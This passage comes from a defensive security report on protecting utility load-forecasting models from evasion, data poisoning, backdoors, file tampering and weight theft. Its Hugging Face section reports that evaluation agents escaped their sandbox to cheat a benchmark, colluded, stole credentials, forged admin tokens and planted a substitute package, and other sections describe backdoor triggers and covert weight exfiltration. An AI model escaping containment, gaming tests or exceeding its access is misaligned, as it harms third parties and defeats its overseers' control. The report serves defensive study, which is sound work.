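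An attacker can gain a lot of influence with little work by tampering with the cleaning step. Suppose the distributor's software discards any reading above 12 megawatts on this feeder as a sensor fault. An attacker who lowers the limit to 9 megawatts removes the peaks of the hottest afternoons, and the software fills the gaps by interpolating between the lower readings on either side. The next model is then trained on data without the real peaks, even though every meter was accurate and every message was authentic.

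Fault detectors need someone to label past events, but a load forecaster doesn't, because the correct answer for Monday's forecast is Tuesday's reading. That reading is later used as an input too. In *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculate how far one alteration spreads. If each training example contains L past readings and H future ones, a run of k altered readings enters L + H + k − 1 examples. With 12 past and 12 future readings, three false values affect 26 examples.

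### Altering the inputs of a finished forecaster

When a model is already in service, its weights stay fixed and the attacker can change only the inputs, x. The attacker looks for a set of small changes, δ, that makes the forecast f(x + δ) as wrong as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i

L measures the forecast error, y is the correct value and ε limits the size of each change so that nobody notices it. The attacker doesn't know tomorrow's load, so attackers commonly use the model's forecast from unaltered inputs as y. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which direction to move each input, take a small step, cut any change larger than ε back to ε and repeat. Without a copy, the attacker can estimate the direction by sending the model pairs of slightly different inputs and comparing the forecasts.

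Small changes to a forecasting model's input data don't always have much effect. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) tested attacks on models for ten wind farms that changed only the wind speeds, by at most about 0.5 metres per second. The average error rose from 12.9% to 15.3% of installed capacity, while random noise raised it only to 13.0%. Making the forecast follow a shape chosen by the attacker was much harder. In one example it took changes of about 10 metres per second, which would be difficult to miss.

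Even a small forecast error can matter when a decision leaves no margin. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) simulates recovery from a blackout on a 123-bus test network split into four islands. Operators reconnect each island in stages and rely on a forecast of the load that will return. The simulated attacker altered only weather data, which often comes from outside companies over links without strong authentication. In one island, four altered values were enough to make the second stage fail, leaving 81% of the load there without power. In a run with eight altered values, the real load at that stage was 2,844 kilowatts, less than 1% above the forecast of 2,822, but the inverters that balanced the island could not raise their output fast enough.

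Another island had enough spare capacity to recover despite the attack. Chao and colleagues counted a stage as failed when their model found no workable way to run the network as planned. A control-room crew might make such a plan work by reconnecting fewer customers, so the 81% is better read as a measure of the plan's fragility than as a prediction.

### Forecast error and cost

In demand response, electricity users rely on price forecasts to shift their consumption to cheaper hours. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, attacked a neural network that predicts German day-ahead prices from forecasts of load, wind and solar output and the previous day's prices. They then used the false forecasts to schedule four simulated industrial plants for November 2024 and calculated what the plants would have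 paid at the real prices.

One attack was designed to make the price forecast as wrong as possible. The other, a mirror attack, was designed to invert the day's price curve so that expensive hours looked cheap. The first attack caused forecast errors two to three times larger, but the mirror attack cost the plants much more money. Each plant has to make a fixed amount of product per day, so adding €30 to every hour's price leaves the same hours cheapest and the schedule unchanged. A smaller error that reorders the hours makes the plant run during more expensive hours.

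The table shows the results of the mirror attack. The attack size is the largest change to any input, measured in standard deviations of that input.

| Plant | Month's saving from demand response | Extra cost at size 0.05 | Extra cost at size 0.1 | Extra cost at size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €1,200 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine | €9,000 | €100 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €3,500 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
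| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €10,100 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

Kortmann and Cramer judged from plots of the altered inputs that a person could easily spot changes larger than 0.1. Up to that size, every plant kept more than 90% of its savings. With changes of 0.5, the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore prices and run at a steady rate. For a simulated plant with a lot of flexibility, the largest attack eliminated nearly all the savings in winter but not in summer, when solar power gives the price curve a strong shape that the attack could not invert.

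These figures are fairly reassuring, especially as the simulated attacker had a full copy of the model, which real attackers would rarely have. But the mirror attack followed a simple rule of thumb, and Kortmann and Cramer expect that an attack designed around the scheduling problem could cost the victim more. The same reasoning should apply to a water company that pumps at night when power is cheap, although its storage limits and penalties would differ.

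### Poisoning the data a model learns from

A poisoning attacker changes the training records, D, into an altered set, D′, and lets the utility do the rest:

maximise A(θ′) over D′, where θ′ = the weights that minimise the training error on D′, and D′ differs from D in at most k values

A measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker's purpose. This problem is harder to solve than altering inputs because it contains a second problem. To find out what a change to the training data does, the attacker must train a model on the changed data or approximate that training.

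The simplest way to tamper with training data needs no optimisation. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) describes a standard test in which the attacker raises a randomly chosen k% of past load values by p%. A model that minimises squared error forecasts the average load for given conditions. If 30% of the records are 20% too high, that average rises by 6%, and so does the forecast. A utility that over-forecasts buys or generates power it doesn't need. Researchers study blackouts by lowering the records instead, because this can leave a utility short of power. The paper also mentions a 2018 cyberattack on a major US provider of load forecasts. Many utilities may depend on the models of one such company.

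*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) covers two attacks that target labels. In label flipping, the attacker mislabels some training examples to make the model worse overall. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds a trigger pattern to some examples and relabels them, so that the model gives the wrong output whenever the trigger appears. A backdoor is harder to discover because the model behaves normally the rest of the time.

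Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, built such a backdoor into forecasters of solar output and other local energy resources. A small pattern in recent readings triggers a false forecast designed to lead the network operator into an expensive decision. To find that forecast, they searched past data for periods that had caused trouble, then adjusted them to do more damage. On four test networks of 13 to 123 buses, operating costs averaged 18.5% above the best possible plan with the triggered model, compared with 1.3% with a clean model. In a separate voltage-control task, 0.8% of voltages went outside their limits with the triggered model, compared with 0.1% with the clean one.

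In one simulated day, the false forecast overestimated solar power, so the operator's batteries didn't charge enough in advance, the network had to buy power at peak prices, and electric vehicle charging was cut. The voltage-regulating transformer and capacitor settings stayed the same. Without a trigger, the backdoored model's errors on the 33-bus network were only slightly larger than a clean model's. Two anomaly detectors were no better than random guessing at spotting the poisoned data.

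This attack requires access at two different times, because the attacker has to place the trigger in the training data and later in the live readings. Chen and colleagues trained the trigger and the forecaster together, so their results apply most directly to a model from a compromised supplier. An outsider who could only edit some records in the historian would probably do worse.

Obioma and colleagues look for backdoors in the data before training. A model can learn a false response only if the readings that follow the trigger differ, on average, from what would naturally have come next. The attacker can vary the trigger and the individual false values but must keep some common component, or the model won't learn the response. The method, SafeTime, picks out moments that are unusual for their time of day and tests whether similar shapes recur at those moments more often than at the same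 hour on other days. When it flags a channel (one meter's series, for example), it replaces all of that channel's target values with estimates from the unflagged channels. The engineers then train the forecaster as usual.

Obioma and colleagues tested the SafeTime defence against four published attacks on one electricity, one weather and three traffic datasets. It found 99.8% of the attacked channels. For the best-known attack, it cut the trigger's effect on the share of forecasts that followed the attacker's target from 64 percentage points to about one. When an attacker knew the method and could test every change against it, SafeTime still flagged 351 of 352 channels. It wrongly flagged 16 of 1,177 channels in clean versions of the five datasets. The method assumes that most channels are clean and can be used to predict the others, which held well for the electricity data. It also needs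 a recurring pattern, so it would probably miss a bias that simply grows.

### A bias of half a percent a day

Suppose an attacker can edit the distributor's stored readings for one feeder. The true load at 16:00 stays at 8.4 megawatts, apart from normal variation, but the attacker inflates the record by a further 0.5% each day. The pipeline raises an alarm when a reading differs from the previous day's by more than 2%.

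| Day | Recorded load (MW) | Change from previous day | Total bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.40 | – | 0% |
| 1 | 8.44 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 8.61 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 8.83 | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 9.28 | 0.5% | 10.5% |

After 20 days the bias is 1.005²⁰ − 1, or about 10.5%, and the check has never raised an alarm. Comparing each reading with the average of the previous seven days would hardly help, because that average rises too and the gap stays at about 2%. If the team retrains the model every week and tests it on the latest data, the test will also miss the bias, since the training and test data contain nearly the same amount of it. A decrease of 0.5% a day would leave the record 9.5% too low after 20 days, which could lead to the same overload as in the earlier repair example.

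Comparing new readings with a frozen reference set would reveal the change. The set holds verified readings from before the attack, stored where the pipeline cannot write. If the team compared readings from similar days and set an alarm at a total difference of 5%, it would notice the change on day 10. The team can also test each newly trained model on the frozen set, because a model trained on inflated data will produce forecasts that are too high.

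However, the alarm doesn't show whether the cause is an attack or drift, which is the loss of accuracy as real conditions move away from the training data. A feeder's load can easily grow 10% in a few hot weeks or as customers install air conditioners. *AI Data Security*, a guidance sheet that the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the usual rule for telling the two apart. Gradual changes are more likely to be drift, and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but an attacker who knows the rule will change the data gradually.

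Independent meter readings can distinguish real growth from tampering. The distributor could add up the readings from its customers' smart meters on the feeder, allow for line losses, and compare the result with the record. Real growth would appear in both. In the example, the customers' total stays the same while the record climbs, and after 20 days the gap is 0.88 megawatts, far more than ordinary meter error. A water company could check its flow records against reservoir levels in the same way. The comparison works only if the second set of readings travels by another route and different user accounts control it.

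Frozen references also go out of date. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a system that detects altered meter readings on their way to a forecaster and repairs them using up to 10,000 stretches of the same customer's clean history. When the history came from the same season, repair removed 62% of the distortion and made the forecast worse in 2% of cases. After a change of season, these figures were 43% and 8%, and for rare events they were 29% and 10%. If nothing in the history resembles the new data, the system does not attempt a repair and instead uses a simple forecast that carries recent values forward. A distributor would need reference data from every season and would have to have someone verify each addition, since automatic updates would let the slow bias in.

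### Weather feeds, purchased data and pooled records

The distributor can secure its own database but has little control over how a weather company handles its data. The weakness may also lie further upstream. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, an AI weather model from Google. By changing less than 0.1% of its input observations, roughly what a single satellite contributes, they produced false forecasts of hurricanes, heat waves and heavy rain. They could also hide real events, and in one test they moved the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. Even under ideal conditions, detection caught fewer than 3.1% of the attacks. *Forecasting Fails* (2025) also found AI weather models highly vulnerable to altered inputs.

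Few attackers can tamper with satellite data. Imgrund and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had the full weather model, although leading models are usually public. Most utilities are more likely to face an attacker who inserts false values between the weather company and the pipeline. A signed feed prevents that, but it doesn't help if the forecast was wrong before it was signed. A second weather supplier and the utility's own thermometers can expose a false temperature for this afternoon, but not a false forecast for the day after tomorrow.

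Purchased and public datasets carry a similar risk. Some large public image collections are lists of web links, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later users download. The NSA estimates that gaining enough control for an effective attack costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one collection. The risk extends to a utility that trains a model on such images to spot damaged insulators, or buys a model from a company that did. If the publisher lists a hash for each file (a short code calculated from its contents), users can detect and discard any file that has changed since the hash was calculated.

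CISA also warns that centralised operational data helps an attacker plan, and the backdoor experiments illustrate why. Chen and colleagues needed past readings to find periods that had been expensive for the operator, and they tested each variable in turn to see which did the most damage. An attacker who obtained a pooled archive of loads, outages and operating decisions would have much of the same material. The distributor can reduce this risk by giving each model only the columns it needs and by keeping network diagrams out of the shared store.

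### Practices for protecting the data

The NSA sheet covers three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. It lists ten practices, which the table groups by what they prevent.

| Protection | Practices in the sheet | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Use reliable sources and log the path of the data | Data of unknown origin, untraceable changes | False readings from a trusted source |
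| Hashes and signatures | Verify integrity in storage and transport; sign the data and every revision | Changes made after signing | Values that were false when signed |
| Access control | Classify data and restrict access; process it on trusted infrastructure | Writes by outsiders and by staff who have no need | A stolen account or a dishonest insider |
| Storage | Encrypt data; use certified storage; apply privacy techniques such as masking; erase old drives securely | Theft of stored copies and tampering with them | Anything an authorised program does |
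| Checks before retraining | Repeat the risk assessment regularly | Known problems that would otherwise reach the next model | Slow changes that pass each check |

Cleaning legitimately changes the data in a pipeline, so the distributor should sign each raw reading when it arrives and keep it. The cleaning software then stores its result as a new entry with its own signature and a note of what it changed. The NSA recommends an append-only database for this purpose, in which nobody can overwrite an earlier entry. If the attacker in the slow-poisoning example edited the stored readings, the signatures would no longer match, but only the reference set or the independent meter would help if the attacker inflated the readings before the distributor signed them.

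NSA's sheet recommends checking the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, aborting the run and auditing the whole database. Aborting a run should cause little disruption for a load forecaster, since last month's version can usually stay in service for another week. The sheet also recommends filtering out anomalies before every training run. Shi and colleagues give each batch of readings an identifier and a hash, and attach the detector's verdict, any repair, the forecasts before and after, and the operator's actions. A utility could use these records to work out afterwards which decisions rested on altered data.

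*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) lists further defences, including using a small trusted dataset to guide training and rejecting any sample that makes the model less accurate. The rejection method depends on the data used to measure accuracy, so the frozen reference set is the safer choice. If the distributor used last week's inflated readings instead, genuine readings would appear to make the model worse, and the method would reject them.

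### Robust training and its cost

Adversarial training can protect forecasters as well as attack detectors. At each step, the software works out the most damaging small changes to the current examples and trains the model on the result:

minimise, over the weights θ, the average of [the largest L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε]

In the wind-farm study, this reduced the average error under attack from 15.30% to 14.99% of installed capacity, but raised the error on normal days from 12.90% to 13.24%. Because the increase was slightly larger than the reduction, the method would lower the overall average error only if the model were under attack more than half the time. Both differences are small compared with the variation between wind farms, and a utility might accept the higher error on normal days if a single bad forecast could do serious damage. Training also takes much longer, since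 each example in that study needed 100 steps to find the worst changes. Shi and colleagues add that the method can require a lot of computation for large models and may prepare them only for the attacks they have seen.

Adversarial training doesn't address poisoning, because it treats the recorded answers as correct. Robust regression does, by giving less weight to records that fit badly. In the example where 30% of past loads are 20% too high, forecasting the median load for given conditions instead of the average would reduce the error to well below 6%, because most of the records are still right. But after a few months of slow poisoning, most of the recent records would be wrong, so the median would be wrong too.

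Relabelling can do less harm to accuracy. Obioma and colleagues found that SafeTime reduced the error on normal inputs in most of their tests, though they compared it with a poisoned model that had no defence. A utility with clean data would gain nothing from SafeTime and would lose some detail in any channel flagged by mistake.

Methods that give less weight to unusual records also tend to give less weight to genuine extremes. The hottest afternoon in ten years looks like an outlier, and a forecasting model trained to disregard such days will be least accurate when the network has the least spare capacity. The distributor can limit this by checking extreme readings against the customers' meters before training and keeping those that the meters confirm.

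## Theft and alteration of stored models

A trained model is stored as a set of files. An attacker who can read those files can copy the model, and write access lets them change its forecasts without altering any input readings.

The example distributor's forecaster has four parts. The weights are about ten million numbers, stored at four bytes each in a 40-megabyte file. The preprocessing code cleans and rescales new readings in the same way as the training data. A configuration file lists the inputs, feeders and constants such as the 12-megawatt cleaning limit. The version record shows which data and code produced the model, how it performed in tests and which version should be in service.

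Copies of these files accumulate in several places:

| Place | Who can usually reach the copy | Particular weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training server | Data scientists, scheduled training jobs | Unfinished versions sit beside the training data |
| Registry | The data team, the software that puts models into service | Other copies come from here, so one change spreads |
| Backup | IT administrators, a backup company | Old copies that nobody watches |
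| Supplier's cloud | The endpoint, the supplier's staff | The utility cannot inspect the computers |
| Field device | Installers, the manufacturer, anyone who opens the box | Physical access and slow updates |

Securing the model registry is most important for preventing alteration, but securing backups and forgotten training folders is more important for preventing theft, because an attacker can learn almost as much from last year's copy of a model as from the current one.

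### Replacing or editing the files

The simplest alteration needs no knowledge of machine learning. An attacker with write access to the registry can move the "in service" label from the current version to one the team rejected. The model files stay the same, and the endpoint loads the rejected version the next time it restarts.

An edit can be more precise. Neural networks usually work with rescaled numbers, and the surrounding software converts the result back into megawatts. For the feeder in the example, the conversion might be

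forecast load = 6.0 + 1.5u

where u is the network's output, 6.0 megawatts is the feeder's average load and 1.5 is the standard deviation. On a hot afternoon u is 1.6 and the forecast is 8.4 megawatts. If an attacker changes 1.5 to 1.2 in the configuration file, the forecast drops to 7.92. On an average day u is close to zero, so the forecast hardly moves. The team's accuracy reports would look nearly normal until the first heat wave. A check on the weights file alone would find nothing wrong.

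Editing the weights can be just as easy. The last layer of a forecasting network usually adds a constant to every result, so lowering that constant lowers every forecast without changing the file's size. But the team would probably discover this edit soon, because a constant error shows up when they compare a few days of forecasts with the readings.

### Model files that run code

Some model formats store instructions as well as data. Pickle, a long-established format for saving objects in the Python programming language, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can call other functions on the computer. A pickled model can therefore run its creator's code as soon as someone loads it, before anyone asks for a forecast. The code has the same permissions as the program that loaded the file. On the distributor's training server, those would include reading the historian copy and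 writing to the registry.

Recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, load only a model's weights by default and reject most other content. A utility may still run older software, or an engineer may turn the protection off to load a downloaded model that it blocks. Some models also come with separate code files that the user has to run.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Datasets can carry the same danger, as a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, showed in July 2026. In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test the models' ability to exploit software flaws, with some safeguards turned off. The models, running as agents, escaped their isolated test environment and searched for material that would help them cheat.

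Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the entry to a malicious dataset that made the company's processing software run the attacker's code. The agents then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories.

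The independent evaluator METR examined the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, whereas both companies had described an attempt to steal the answers.

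Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has reported that the agents altered a hosted model. Hugging Face said in its first notice that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software packages were clean. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions. According to the timeline, the agents accessed five customer datasets that seemed to relate to the test, and affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages. OpenAI describes one change to Hugging Face's private source code, in a draft that was never released.

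This conclusion rests mainly on Hugging Face's own reconstruction. METR studied what the agents did and why, but did not examine the state of the hosted files or check OpenAI's report. A utility that recorded the hash of a model it downloaded before July can download the model again and compare the hashes.

An attacker with a different aim could probably have altered some models. One agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. A leaked credential with write access may let an attacker replace the files in its owner's account without breaking into Hugging Face.

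One of the agents also attempted a substitution inside OpenAI's systems, which keep local copies of outside software in a cache. The agent stored its own software in the cache under the name of a trusted package, so the next request for that package could have received the agent's version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload fetched or ran it. A model registry that finds files by name alone has the same weakness. Requesting each file by its hash can prevent this kind of substitution.

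### Backdoors in supplied models

A model that a utility downloads or buys may contain a backdoor. Chen and colleagues built a backdoored solar forecaster that would probably have passed a normal acceptance test. Further training on the utility's own records does not reliably remove such a backdoor.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of TrojAI, a research programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020 to detect backdoors. The programme concentrated on finished models because organisations often acquire them without access to the training data. Its research teams developed two main methods.

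Weight analysis looks for backdoors by checking a model's weights for statistical anomalies, without running the model. It is fast, and it performed best on small models when the defender had a reference set of similar models. On large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint for it to detect.

Trigger inversion works backwards from a bad output to the input pattern that would cause it. In a simplified form for a forecaster, the defender solves

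minimise, over the pattern δ, the average of L(f(x + δ), t) over many inputs x, plus λ × the size of δ

Here f is the forecaster, t is a suspicious output such as a very low load, L measures how far the forecast is from t, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. The defender repeats the search for other values of t. A sound forecaster should need large changes to its inputs before it gives the same wrong answer on every kind of day. If one small pattern is enough, the model may have a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful method, especially as the models grew, but it takes far more computing than weight analysis.

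Weight analysis should work fairly well on a small load forecaster. The distributor has no reference set of clean models, but it could train a few dozen of the same design at modest cost. It would still have to test the detector on forecasters first, because methods that worked on image models often failed on language models, and adapting them took the teams a lot of work.

A positive result does not prove sabotage either. TrojAI's researchers found that models often develop similar weaknesses by learning accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. If one of the distributor's meters was offline over several holidays, the forecaster might learn that a zero from that meter means low demand. An attacker could exploit this shortcut like a planted trigger, so the distributor would want to fix it whatever the cause.

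Removing a backdoor from a model is harder than detecting it. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem, since the available methods reduce the threat but may not eliminate it. The distributor can discard a suspect forecasting model and train a new one on verified records, but it can't do this with a supplier's large language model.

Detection is also much less promising for language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments) allows 125 trillion three-token triggers, and an attacker can also use a topic or the course of a conversation as the trigger. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection computationally infeasible at this scale. They recommend that organisations combine checks on a model's origin with filtering and monitoring while it runs.

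### Memory faults in a running model

Weights can also change in memory while the file on disk stays intact. Memory chips hold each bit as a small electrical charge. A program that rapidly accesses one row of cells can disturb the neighbouring row and flip some of its bits, an effect called Rowhammer.

Flipping one bit in a model's weights can sharply reduce its accuracy. In the common 16-bit format for weights, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into 32,768. In 2025, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar at the University of Toronto used Rowhammer to flip bits in the memory of an NVIDIA graphics processor. One well-placed flip cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%.

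The attacker has to run a program on the same physical processor as the model, so the risk applies mainly to shared cloud hardware. Such large errors are also easy to notice. No engineer would believe a forecast of thousands of megawatts for one feeder, so in practice the utility would lose the forecast. An automatic controller needs input limits for the same protection.

Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits, but it slowed the Toronto team's models by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. Checking the stored file won't reveal a flipped bit in memory, but the distributor can send the running model a fixed test input every few minutes and compare the output with the known result. Reloading the model from disk restores the correct weights.

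### Stealing a small model and a large one

The time a thief needs to copy a model over a network depends largely on the model's size. The table compares a connection of 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) a second with a strict limit of one gigabyte a day on outgoing data.

| Model | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at one gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distributor's forecaster | 40 MB | 3.2 seconds | Uses 4% of the first day's allowance |
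| Large general-purpose model | 1 TB | 22 hours | 1,000 days |
| The same model, compressed 16 times | 62.5 GB | 83 minutes | 63 days |
| The same model, compressed 160 times | 6.25 GB | 8 minutes | 6 days |

Limits on outgoing traffic therefore make a large model much harder to steal but barely protect a small one. Compression makes these limits less effective. Companies already compress models by a factor of two to four, but their versions have to work immediately. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves can compress a model further, because they can repair the damaged copy later with more training.

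Brown and colleagues divided a model's weights into small groups, replaced each group with an entry from a codebook, and repeated the process on the remaining errors. This reduced a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. They describe this as 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is nearer 14-fold. They then repaired the model with one billion tokens of further training, about 0.01% of the original amount, and its accuracy on a general knowledge test was only 1.6% lower than before compression. A model with random weights did no better than chance after the same training, so the compressed file must have preserved most of what the original model had learned.

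The evidence for 160-fold compression is much weaker. The weights of a 70-billion-weight model stayed close to their original values when compressed to 0.1 bits each. From this, Brown and colleagues suggest only that a thief might be able to repair the compressed model.

They also calculated how compression affects the chance of getting caught. Their thief already has access to the unencrypted weights on a server and smuggles them out inside ordinary answers to accounts under the thief's control. The theft takes

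T = M / (E × N × s)

days, where M is the compressed size of the model, E is the data that the server sends to each user per day, N is the number of accounts and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a probability p of noticing the theft each day, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. With p at 1%, a theft that takes 100 days succeeds about 37% of the time. Compressed 16-fold, it takes about six days and succeeds 94% of the time.

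Traffic limits can still protect a small model at the endpoint if they match what the service needs to send. The distributor's endpoint returns 48 hourly values for about 100 feeders every hour. At four bytes a value, this is less than half a megabyte a day. With a limit of one megabyte a day, stealing the forecaster through the endpoint would take at least 40 days. The registry can't have such a low limit, because engineers download whole models from it for their work.

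### What a thief learns from a utility's model

A leading general-purpose model is valuable because of what it can do. The distributor's forecasting model has almost no resale value, but it contains information about one particular network.

The configuration file lists each feeder with its average load and normal variation. It also contains the 12-megawatt cleaning limit, so an attacker knows the largest false reading that the pipeline will accept. The attacker can run the model with different temperatures and dates to learn when each feeder is likely to be busiest, and can test false readings on the copy without leaving a trace in the distributor's logs.

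A stolen model that estimates voltages or line flows could reveal more than a stolen forecasting model, which does not contain the wiring diagram or switch positions. To make these estimates, a model has to learn how the parts of the network affect one another, so it might give an attacker a rough substitute for the network data needed for a hidden false data injection attack. A stolen fault detector would show how large a change can be before it triggers an alarm.

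The distributor can't cancel a stolen model as it would a password. It can retrain the model, but customers still use power in much the same way, so the stolen copy only gradually becomes less useful.

Utilities that use a general-purpose model may also have a small file worth stealing. If the distributor's chatbot runs on a model with public weights, a thief gains nothing by copying those weights. But the distributor may have trained a 200-megabyte add-on with its fault reports and manuals, and a thief could copy that file in 16 seconds at 100 megabits per second. An attacker can also copy a model's abilities without access to its files, by sending it large numbers of queries. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers this method.

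### Confirmed thefts

No theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

The closest case since then appears to be a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. In early October 2026, intruders used internal credentials to enter some customers' accounts. On 9 November, Fireworks confirmed that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). According to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), the incomplete models included weights, and the company's first notice had reported no sign of access to customers' models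 or datasets.

Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that a criminal group seeking money carried out the first attack on Fireworks. In a second breach, on 24 October, intruders reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider and obtained more customer data.

Unauthorised access does not prove that the intruders kept a working copy, and an incomplete model may be of little use to them. No theft of a finished closed model therefore seems to have been publicly confirmed yet, though companies may have missed or concealed some cases. The Fireworks case is more relevant to most utilities than a theft from a leading AI developer would be, because Fireworks hosts models for its customers, as the distributor's cloud company does. Fireworks took about a month to correct its first notice, so a utility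 should treat a supplier's early assurances as provisional.

### Protecting the files

The easiest improvement is to accept only formats that hold just numbers and a plain description of them, such as Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed. Converting an older file usually means loading it once, and engineers should do this on an isolated computer that holds no passwords. Conversion removes hidden code but not altered weights or backdoors. Someone still has to review the preprocessing code as a program.

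Hashes reveal a changed file only if the attacker can't replace the hash as well. Digital signatures solve this problem if the cryptography is sound. When a model passes its tests, a release computer calculates the hash of every file, adds the version number and signs the list with a private key. The endpoint has a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. Every time the endpoint loads the model, it recalculates the hashes and checks the signature, and it rejects the model if a hash differs or the signature is invalid. For a 40-megabyte model, this typically takes less than a second.

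The signed list has to include the configuration and preprocessing code, or the change from 1.5 to 1.2 would go unnoticed. The endpoint has to run the check when it loads the model, because a file can change on the disk after a safe download. It also has to compare the version number with the one approved for service, or an attacker could restore an older, inferior version that still has a valid signature.

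Anyone who steals the private key can use it to sign anything. During the July incident, agents obtained the key that OpenAI's package server used to sign administrators' access tokens and made themselves an administrator token. On 19 July, other agents recovered key material that the earlier agents had left in the cache and used it to regain administrator access. These keys controlled access rather than model releases, but a model-signing key needs the same protection. The distributor can keep it in a separate hardware module that signs files on request and never releases the key.

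A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since someone with the key signed them, but not that the model was sound. The release computer would still sign a forecaster that the distributor had trained on slowly inflated load records, and a supplier could sign a model built on a public model that contained a backdoor. The tests before signing therefore matter as much as the signature. They should include the frozen reference set, extreme weather and, for a supplied model, a search for backdoor triggers.

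A bill of materials lists what went into a model, including any base model, the datasets, the software libraries and their versions. It does not detect tampering, but if researchers later find a backdoor in a public model, the distributor can immediately see which of its own models were built from it. The list should also record where every copy is. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the models behind the July attack by 23 July, then found another saved version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

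Few people or programs need permission to change a model in service. The training job can submit a new version, a second person can approve it, and the endpoint only needs to read it. Shared accounts undermine this separation. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for a package server, and agents used that credential and a flaw in the server to gain administrator access. OpenAI then removed the shared credential from new workloads.

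Encryption at rest makes a stolen disk or backup useless without the key. It does not stop an attacker who controls the server while the model is running, because the server must decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing addresses this by processing the data inside a protected part of the processor that the server's administrators cannot read. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security measures. They ranked a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth, but engineers still have to design and build it. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

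The distributor probably doesn't need special hardware for its forecaster. Running it on an ordinary server on an isolated network would remove the cloud copy, but the distributor would have to maintain the server. Field devices need more care because people may be able to reach them with just a ladder. If each device stores only the model for its own location, encrypted with a key unique to that device, a thief who opens one learns about only one feeder.

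The distributor should keep several earlier versions of the model offline so that operators have something to run when a check fails. It should practise restoring them, because an old model may not work with new preprocessing code. It has to restore the complete package, since restoring only the weights would leave an altered configuration file in place. The latest earlier version may also be unsafe if someone had been poisoning the training data for months, so the team should test each candidate on the frozen reference set before putting it into service and use the spreadsheet in the meantime.

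## Cloud services and supplier connections

Signatures and offline copies protect the model files that the distributor stores, but the copy in daily use runs on a cloud company's computers. An attacker who steals an account or finds a flaw in a connected service may be able to read the data, or change or block the forecast, without altering any model file.

### A request and its answer

The route below follows *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in January 2026 with agencies from six other countries. Every connection should start inside the OT network, so that no outside computer can open one. The distributor copies its historian over a one-way outbound link into a demilitarised zone, a separate network between OT and the office. Office software queries this copy instead of the original.

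| Step | Where someone checks identity | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The historian sends new readings to its copy in the intermediate zone | The copy accepts data only from the historian's certificate | Utility |
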